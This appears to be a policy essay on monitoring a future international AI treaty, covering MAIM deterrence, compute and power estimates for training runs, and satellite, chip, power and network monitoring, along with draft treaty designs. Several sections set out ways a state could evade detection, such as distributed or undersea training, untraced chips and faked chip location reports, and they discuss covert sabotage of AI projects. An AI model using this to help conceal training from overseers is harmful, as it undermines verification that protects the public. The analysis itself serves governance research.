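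The centre moved to Kazakhstan, and its headquarters have been in Astana since 2015, according to Korzhumbayev's *Kazakhstan strengthens its role as a regional hub for science*. It survived because several governments belonged to it, whereas the Nuclear Cities Initiative depended on a single agreement between Washington and Moscow and ended when that agreement did. But the centre had lost Russia, which had by far the most weapons scientists.

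### The two centres in 2026

The Astana centre is still operating. Its governing board held its 83rd meeting in Armenia on 21 and 22 October 2026, according to the ISTC's website. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Norway, South Korea and several states of Central Asia and the Caucasus were among the parties at a meeting in Astana in June 2024, but Russia was not. By August 2025 the centre had supported more than 4,500 projects involving over 76,000 scientists since its foundation, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025).

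Much of the ISTC's work now has little to do with weapons scientists. The ISTC announced that its board had approved three Japanese-funded projects in December 2025. They will study how wild cereals cope with radioactive contamination in Kazakhstan, and how to make hydrogen from sunlight in Tajikistan and from farm waste in Armenia. In the autumn of 2026 the centre helped organise a conference in Kyrgyzstan on diseases that spread from animals to people. This work may be worthwhile, but most of the Soviet bomb designers the founders had in mind in 1992 have long since retired or died.

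The Ukrainian centre kept closer to its original task. Over three decades it put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). In 2022 Russia's defence ministry accused the centre of giving grants for Pentagon research on biological weapons, which the centre and Western governments rejected. After the invasion that year, it also looked for work for Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war. American representatives attended its board meeting in Moldova in September 2025, when the centre approved $16.2 million in funding for the year.

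Four months later, on 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the centre, one of 66 international organisations that his administration listed as contrary to American interests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the organisations "anti-American, useless, or wasteful", but the order included no reason specific to the centre. The Astana centre was not on the list.

The order told departments to take immediate steps to leave "as soon as possible", according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), but it did not itself complete the withdrawal. It is not clear whether the withdrawal has since taken legal effect. In practice, the United States has decided to stop taking part in the centre and paying for it.

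Western officials told the Kyiv Post that the US withdrawal from the centre could leave sensitive materials less secure (*Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog*). That may exaggerate the centre's role, since it mainly funds research and training, and the IAEA inspects Ukraine's nuclear plants. The withdrawal is more likely to reduce support for scientists with dangerous skills in a country at war, where the original reasons for paying them have become stronger again. The European Union remains a major donor.

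## Whether the tools for sabotaging AI projects could monitor them

American agencies monitored compliance with SALT and the INF Treaty, whose limits both governments had accepted. No treaty yet limits the training of AI systems. The best-known proposal for restraining a rival's AI programme relies on the threat of sabotage, which intelligence services and armed forces would have to prepare. Much of that preparation is learning what the rival is building, which treaty monitors would also have to do.

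### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

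They fear that one state will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. That state might then develop military technology that nobody could counter, such as a way to find every nuclear submarine or a reliable missile defence, so that its rivals could no longer deter it. Or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country. A rival would therefore feel threatened whether the project succeeded or failed.

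The path that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times faster than a human researcher. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a small lead could become decisive.

Under MAIM, a state that attempted this would expect its rivals to disable the project. The mildest step is espionage against the developer's offices, staff and messages, which requires knowing which organisations and people matter. The next is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or secretly spoiling its training, which requires knowing which training run is dangerous and how the developer conducts it. An attacker planning an open cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply would need to know which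 sites the project depends on and who else relies on them. Commanders planning a physical attack would also want to know who might die and whether the developer could resume the work elsewhere. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI, and a government considering those would need to be very sure of its evidence.

Before taking any step beyond espionage, a state must also judge that the project is a bid for dominance rather than, say, a consumer service. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to make that distinction together, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat MAIM as an example of arms control. That stretches the term, because states could practise MAIM without agreeing on anything.

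### Whether dangerous progress would be visible

A state that relies on sabotage has to recognise a dangerous project in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that it could. Agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which may not be visible from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than the leading American models. The release surprised senior officials in Washington, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years.

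Arnold describes two errors that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and set off an attack. Or they might miss an important new model design and do nothing. Agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might happen too quickly for anyone to interpret it.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. AI improves gradually, so a developer could advance in small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

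Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to these and other critics that September. They agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but said that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. A frightened government that knew little might attack anyway, and clear warnings and graduated steps would make this less likely. They also cited projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They denied that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival seems eager to test the limit.

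They are right that giving up MAIM would not make AI projects any easier to see. But a mistake does more harm when the response is sabotage. If the United States had sabotaged the suspicious Soviet silos of 1973 instead of asking about them, it would have attacked launch control posts that the agreement allowed.

The argument about time also depends on outsiders noticing when a recursion begins. Thousands of automated researchers could run on the same chips as a chatbot service, and the building would look the same from above.

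Even a developer's internal data can be hard to interpret. Pretraining loss, a common measure, shows how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that this loss has been falling four to ten times faster at OpenAI since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability tests showed no matching acceleration, and researchers disagree about why. Capabilities can also improve while loss barely changes. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities because later training had improved them, so a spy who obtained only the loss figures would have missed the improvement.

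### How large a forbidden training run would be

An agreement would probably limit something that agencies can measure or estimate. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A limit on compute can be turned into a number of chips:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

A state that wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs about 32,000 chips if each performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That speed is roughly 40 per cent of the rated maximum of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the other equipment, the chips draw 45 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses a similar figure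 of about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each.

Newer chips make the site smaller. A chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and needs roughly 2 kilowatts, so the same run needs about 13,000 chips and 26 megawatts.

| Training compute | H100 chips for 90 days | Power | Blackwell chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
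| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 130 | 0.26 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |

The table covers the range of outright bans in the proposed agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared. The strictest ban would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, and the loosest above 10²⁷.

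A state that wanted to hide a run could use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 H100s, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days while drawing 14 megawatts. It might also divide the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Seven such groups could complete the 90-day run, each drawing about 7 megawatts.

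Anthropic published information on 4 December 2026 that makes the problem look harder. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) quotes the company as saying that many models used "considerably less" and adds that the figures include the later stages of training. backslashN called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

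In the same discussion, however, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. He suggested a possible figure of 3×10²⁶ operations for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, which would take 96,000 H100s running for 90 days. A secret project would also need chips for experiments and failed runs, and many more to run thousands of automated researchers. The table therefore shows only the minimum for a single run.

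Outside analysts had overestimated the compute of a company that sells its models openly and publishes reports on them. An agency trying to estimate a secret project's compute from the size of its buildings would have less information.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called compute the most robust guide to what an AI system can do, citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent with performance on standard tests. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. Both can be right, because more compute usually produces a better model at any given time, but each year developers need less of it to reach the same level. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss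 some capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). With the lower threshold, the smallest site that an agency had to find would also be a tenth of the size.

### Comparing the capabilities

The tools that would guide or carry out sabotage could contribute different things to monitoring, and only some of them could also do harm.

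| Capability | What it could show | What it could miss | Could it also cause damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat imaging | Large data centres, their construction and whether they are running | Small or hidden sites, and what the chips are computing | No |
| Power data | A site's approximate size and how steadily it operates | Whether the power goes to AI training | Only if it comes from access to the grid's controls |
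| Chip tracking | Who bought the chips, and sometimes where they are | Chips missing from the records, and how owners use them | Only if the chips have a remote off-switch |
| Human sources | Plans, purposes and research methods | Whatever the sources do not know or will not tell | Yes, if the source works inside the project |
| Network access | Code, training records and test results | Work on isolated networks | Yes |
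| Means of damage | Nothing by themselves | Everything | Yes |

### Satellites and heat imaging

Analysts can recognise a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s, drawing about 10 megawatts, would fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, which would need rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the building would stand out in a photograph. Smaller sites are harder to recognise this way, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

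They also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but it suggests that the single 45-megawatt site in the example would be identifiable in satellite images. The same run might go undetected if it were divided between seven sites, as might a run of 10²⁵ operations.

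Heat images can help show whether a data centre is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that its temperature may stay within a narrow range all day because the chips run constantly. But satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and they cannot show whether the centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A state could also hide a site underground or under water. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that building underground can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and that a very large project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Teague and colleagues concluded that heat sensors would probably not detect a training run with 100,000 H100s on the seabed, except in shallow, calm water. Building the site would be more conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables and most are easy to track.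 Repairs would also be a serious problem, because many common faults need a technician on the spot, and Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively hiding it. The 32,000 chips in the example fall within that range. Satellites are more useful for directing inspectors to suspicious buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that images could help most when combined with inspections.

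### Power data

Electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how much computing a site can do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a site's energy consumption into an approximate number of operations. If agencies knew that a data centre with H100s had drawn 45 megawatts for 90 days, they could work out that it might have trained a model using 10²⁶ operations. They would not know whether it had, because the site could have used the same electricity to serve customers or run other software.

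Power data work best for large sites. A 2023 estimate, which probably missed some private and Chinese facilities, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. An intelligence service could examine a list of that length, although it would have to exclude cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

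The agency would also have to get the data. A utility might provide its records under an agreement, but otherwise someone would have to steal them. A data centre with its own power plant may not appear in the grid's records. Scher and Thiergart also expect power readings to be a poor way to tell training from other work if the operator is trying to deceive the monitor.

### Tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

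That search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but they expect about a million to stay untraced. If those were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate survey of large sites, Epoch AI located only 15 per cent of the chips.

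A state might avoid the records by making its own chips or using older ones. Chips could report their own location, but someone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself could fake the reports. Even a complete register would not show how anyone was using the chips.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, explain that past arms agreements relied on physical measurements that independent experts could check, such as the neutron readings that helped INF inspectors tell an SS-20 from an SS-25. Chips and electricity can be measured this way, but there is no comparable test of whether an AI system will be dangerous.

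### Human sources

People inside a project can say what a building is for and whether researchers have found a better algorithm. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), expect agencies to watch rival countries' AI researchers for changes in behaviour that might mean they had joined a secret project. They also expect agencies to investigate possible front companies and try to penetrate foreign intelligence services. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research itself, with a separate group for covert projects.

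Human sources can include whistleblowers as well as recruited spies. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Wasil and colleagues admit that a determined government might stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, so human sources might help China more than the West.

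Recruiting the right agent takes luck, as Helms warned, and the odds are worse for small AI projects because fewer people know about them. A source may also lie or repeat someone else's lie. Arnold expects states to release false information that makes their progress look slower than it is. An intelligence service could check a source's account against satellite images or chip records, but these would help little if the account concerned an algorithm.

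### Network access and the cybersecurity dilemma

An agency with access to a developer's computers could read code, training records, test results and staff messages. These would be more direct evidence than any other remote method could provide, and the agency could use them to answer many questions that it couldn't answer with other tools. It might learn that a training run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, or that AI systems had taken over the research.

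The evidence would be hard to use, though. If a government published it, the developer would learn of the intrusion and cut off the access, much as revealing an intercepted missile signal in the 1970s could have led the Soviet Union to encrypt it. The accused state could also claim the intruders had forged the records, and outsiders could not easily rule this out, because someone who can read a file can sometimes change it.

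Agencies can use the same access to monitor a rival's AI project or to steal from it. Arnold sees only a fine line between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors place the theft of a model above the threshold for covert sabotage, although copying it leaves the original intact. An agency would already have crossed that threshold if it copied a model, even just to check its size.

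The greatest difficulty is that access used for monitoring can also be used to prepare an attack. A reconnaissance satellite's pictures can help a commander choose a target, but the attack still needs a separate weapon. An intruder who can read a developer's systems, by contrast, may already have most of what is needed to disrupt them.

This problem is an instance of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is at its worst when offensive and defensive preparations look alike and attackers have the advantage. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to computer networks in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He argued that states break into each other's networks partly to defend themselves by learning about threats. But a state that may want to launch a serious cyberattack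 one day also has to gain access and study the system in advance. A government that discovers an intruder can often find out where it has been, but not what it intended to do next.

Suppose two states have agreed to use no more than 10²⁶ operations in any AI training run. The first breaks into the second's main AI laboratory solely to read its training records. The second discovers the intrusion but cannot tell whether the first meant to check compliance or sabotage the next run. It moves the work to an isolated network, a sensible precaution in either case. The first state then loses its best evidence and sees its rival becoming more secretive.

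MAIM could make that misunderstanding worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its AI projects and refuses transparency and negotiation despite earlier acts of sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. But a state that had found foreign intruders in its laboratories would have an innocent reason to harden them, and could reasonably fear that inspectors would help the next attack.

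Network access is also easy to lose, since a routine software update may close it. An agency that wants to be able to sabotage a project may therefore feel pressure to act before it loses access. Arnold describes how each side might then strike first because it expects the other to. The consequences could be severe, since Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

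Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by saying that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are already these agencies' "mandate", even when little is at stake. Governments do regularly discover foreign intrusions, and they have rarely responded with force. But an intruder is easier to tolerate when it is probably only spying. Once a government has announced that it will sabotage dangerous AI projects, its rivals have less reason to assume that its intrusions are only for spying.

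A promise of non-interference, like the one that began protecting satellites in 1972, would not be easy to apply to computer networks. A state that agreed to leave foreign intruders in its networks alone would give up some secrecy, as it did with satellites, and would also leave itself open to attack.

### What the means of damage could contribute

Weapons and harmful software do not provide evidence of compliance. They might discourage cheating by making it riskier, but using them can destroy the evidence that a monitor needs.

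Covert sabotage has to look like an ordinary fault, and large training runs fail often, as Meta's interruptions show. A developer that feared sabotage might therefore suspect it whenever something went wrong. Sabotage could also mislead the government that carried it out, because analysts there who didn't know about it might conclude from the training run's poor results that the rival's project was harmless.

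Aarne and Petrie cite Operation Outside the Box, Israel's attack on a secret Syrian nuclear site, as an example of intelligence agencies identifying undeclared facilities for the IAEA. It is a poor model because the intelligence could have guided an inspection while the building was still standing, but Israel used it for an attack first. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the United States did not brief the IAEA until the following April. By the time inspectors reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the original had very likely been a reactor.

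Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will move in the other direction, starting with espionage and sabotage and later adding verification. They argue that governments won't adopt verification without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability could give them one. That is plausible, because a state that expects sabotage may prefer inspections. But the threat of sabotage also gives it a reason to hide its chips and isolate its networks before any talks begin.

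Such a change would affect some agencies much more than others. Analysts who study satellite images, electricity use and chip sales could do nearly the same work under an agreement as they would to prepare for sabotage. Intelligence officers who break into networks could also help with monitoring, but only through access that the other side would have good reason to fear. Units that prepare attacks would have no monitoring work to do, so they would have little reason to support an agreement.

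## Proposals for the agencies' part in an AI agreement, and the objections

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for turning the units that would sabotage AI projects into monitors of an AI agreement. Existing designs assign monitoring to intelligence analysts, inspectors or engineers. Most give the sabotage units no role, and at least one keeps them in reserve.

That design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it through a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware. Except in emergencies, the state would first have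 to try sanctions and similar measures. It would also have to explain its attack publicly as soon as security allowed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this right to attack.

Sabotage units would therefore do much the same work under the treaty as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but with legal authority. That might make them less hostile to an agreement, but it would not give them a reason to want it to succeed, because they would be needed most when it was failing.

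The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, comes closest to proposing a new job for people with these skills. In a 2026 report, it called for a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. Intelligence services and other skilled operators would look for ways to cheat the checks. IFP also suggested a contest in which each team runs a small computing cluster and makes mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

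People who break into networks for a living would be good at this testing, and a rival would have no reason to fear it, because the targets would be test equipment. But IFP wants the testing to improve the technology, not to win over the units that prepare attacks, and it would probably occupy only a few of those units' people.

### Who would collect the evidence and who would judge it

Three designs give security agencies a part in monitoring, and a treaty could combine them.

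| Design | Who collects | Who judges | What agencies gain | What agencies lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by each state's own agencies | Intelligence services | Their own government | A new task and a case for more money | Some freedom to hide their own country's projects |
| Mutual inspection of data centres | The other side's inspectors and jointly approved devices | Each government | Direct evidence of how a rival uses its chips | Privacy at their own computing sites |
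| International inspectorate | The inspectorate, with tips from national services | A council of member states | Access they could not get alone, and findings that others may believe | Some control over their information and sources |

IFP favours monitoring by national agencies as a fallback. If AI advanced quickly, governments might want an agreement before engineers had finished the devices needed to check it. Intelligence agencies would then have to find a rival's large computing sites and work out what they were being used for. IFP compares this to how American intelligence agencies track nuclear material and help the IAEA. It also wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint organisation to study Chinese technology, with shared access to raw intelligence. That organisation would report on AI dangers, evasion of export controls and broken commitments.

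This arrangement is the closest to SALT and would require the least from the agencies, which already have reasons to do most of the work. Its weakness is that each government would judge the other using evidence that it might refuse to show anyone. IFP's proposed targets also include the computer systems of Chinese laboratories, so a monitoring programme could look like preparation for an attack.

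*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, is the fullest study of mutual inspection. It concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a "mutually verified data center".

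Scher and colleagues describe more intrusive checks. Inspectors would have continuous access to each site, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments to measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the work an operator had declared to see whether the results matched. Training needs faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could require slow cables at sites not allowed to train models.

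These rules would apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group of that size, running efficiently, would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Many military and intelligence computing centres would also exceed the threshold, including some that do no AI work. Scher and colleagues expect the owners of these centres to object, and would therefore allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. This would make the treaty easier for the agencies to accept, but physical inspection would be lightest where a government could most easily hide a secret project.

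The same draft includes an international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. It would combine information from intelligence services with declarations, inspection results and whistleblower reports, but would have no spies or satellites of its own. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the treaty's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

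The United States and China would at first be the council's only members, and challenge inspections would need consensus. The draft would therefore apparently let either country block an inspection of its own territory.

The inspectorate would also have to give the United States and China everything it learned, unfiltered. This would reward the two intelligence communities likely to supply the most information, whereas the UN's second inspectorate in Iraq gave national services nothing in return for their tips. But if American and Chinese intelligence received everything inspectors found in an Indian or French data centre, other members could reasonably see the inspectors as spies.

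Scher and colleagues would have Americans and Chinese interview AI researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Article IX*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, would give both jobs to staff from an international agency. That might reassure smaller countries, but the American and Chinese governments, which have the most at stake, would then depend on other people's findings.

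### What earlier treaties did

In April 2026 about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days working with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. One team published its results in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari). The team examined 99 compliance mechanisms, such as a right to inspect a particular kind of site, in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, and sorted the mechanisms by whether the inspectors came from another member state, a body created by the treaty or an existing organisation.

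In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, an international body did the inspecting in 47 per cent of cases. The team thinks this is because two states can arrange to visit each other, but a hundred states cannot easily arrange to visit all the others. An international body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

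*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms, though it counts 31 agreements. It finds that international bodies account for 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that involve challenge inspections. Governments seem to have preferred an outside body for the most confrontational visits. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing the laboratories directly and build an international inspectorate over the longer term, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues would design the inspectorate into the treaty.

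These counts record what governments agreed to, not whether it worked. A treaty with many mechanisms is also counted many times, so the figures for two-state treaties may largely reflect the habits of Washington and Moscow.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses promising not to interfere with national technical means and seven banning concealment, all in treaties between two states. They conclude that such a clause would be new in a treaty with many members, which is the most important result for intelligence agencies.

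That goes too far, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed by 22 states, prohibited both interference and concealment. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests also has a non-interference clause, although it has never come into force. The database may have classified these provisions differently. Either way, diplomats drafting an AI treaty could copy earlier wording, as Scher and colleagues did with the ABM Treaty.

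The finding still points to a real difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reconnaissance satellites in 1972, so both gained from protecting them, but most members of a worldwide AI treaty would have few or none. These members would be promising not to hide from American and Chinese surveillance without getting comparable information about the United States and China. They might want the agencies to share the results, but the agencies would resist if sharing revealed their collection methods.

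The wording of such a promise would also need work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to control much of the monitoring of power, chips and cloud services themselves. A promise written with satellites in mind would not settle whether a government may disconnect a foreign power meter or expel someone who has broken into its network.

Their own design is a new international organisation with two layers of routine checks. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest sites regularly and look into anything odd elsewhere. An unexplained change in computing would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to accuse another. The team argues that states have not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

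An automatic trigger would also help intelligence agencies, because they would less often have to choose, as they did in the 1970s, between exposing a source and not pursuing a suspicion. But it would cause false alarms, since a popular new chatbot might produce the same jump in activity as a secret training run. The most powerful states would also have to agree in advance to inspections they could not stop.

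### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement closer

Daley argued in August 2026 that the problems of verification reinforce one another, so progress on one can make another worse. He imagined a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and undeclared ones would be illegal. The purpose would be to prevent surprises, and neither side would have to stop developing AI.

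AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that they could not alter without leaving traces. A joint secretariat would compare reports drawn from these records with lists of chips, and ask for access if the two did not match.

The records would also reveal other sensitive information. Regular reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers might work out when a new model was due. The inspected state would also have to worry about what better AI systems could extract from the same data in ten years. It would therefore try to limit what it handed over.

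Limited data would leave doubt. For instance, the secretariat might not be able to tell whether several small runs at different companies were parts of one large run. Politicians and security agencies could then demand a higher standard of proof, and so more access, which would renew the fear of spying.

Daley takes his historical example from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's work on the nuclear test ban. A state could weaken the seismic signal of a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This could work, but only if the state had the right geology and could dig the cavity and contain the explosion without anyone noticing. Opponents of a ban assumed these conditions would be easy to meet, and supporters assumed they would be hard. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science did not determine how much risk to accept.

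By this argument, a security agency could block an agreement without lying. It would only need to describe every conceivable way of cheating and ask whether the monitors could rule each one out. But the loop is not inevitable, since the United States and the Soviet Union escaped it when they agreed on the INF Treaty's inspections. No government has yet negotiated limits on AI training, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be in such negotiations.

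Daley also assumes that both sides want to avoid surprise more than they want to cause it. He acknowledges that a state expecting a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part.

### Separating compliance data from secrets

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give monitors only the answer they need and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. For example, a device in a data centre might report that no run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but not what the chips had been computing. Engineers from both sides would first test how much else someone could learn from the device's repeated reports.

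New START's inspectors counted covered objects on a missile in much the same way, but counting them is far simpler than describing the work of thousands of chips. Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says the research does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

IFP lists several technologies that might do this, though it says none is mature. One is a meter that records a data centre's power use and infers what kind of task is running without sending the details outside. Another is an AI inspector that both sides trust to read confidential files. It would report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and its memory would then be erased. This would protect secrets well if it worked, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

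Filterability also does not limit what intelligence services learn by other means. An agency could combine a harmless report from the secretariat with stolen documents and satellite images. The unfiltered sharing in Scher and colleagues' draft would make this easier, so a treaty could hardly include both that sharing rule and Daley's rule.

Even a perfect filter would cover only the data centres a state had declared. It might persuade a military laboratory to accept a meter, since the meter would reveal less than a visitor. It would not help find hidden sites, where suspicion would probably be greatest and governments would still depend on their intelligence agencies. The filter is therefore worth pursuing mainly because it could remove reasonable objections from companies and armed forces.

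Daley's other suggestion may do more about unreasonable objections. The two sides would agree before negotiating on which methods of cheating to test, let independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the remaining uncertainty. A panel with security clearances would handle results that could teach people how to cheat. An agency could still object, but would find it harder to raise a new technical doubt each time an agreement came close. Daley expects this to slow this loop but not end it.

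### What could replace grants for weapons scientists

Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow science centre as a precedent for tracking AI researchers' jobs. Because their treaty would put some researchers out of work, they also point to the centre as evidence that incentives can work alongside penalties.

The comparison is weak at present. Many former Soviet weapons institutes were months behind on wages, so a modest grant mattered a great deal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector would need almost four times their salary to match the bottom of the engineers' range.

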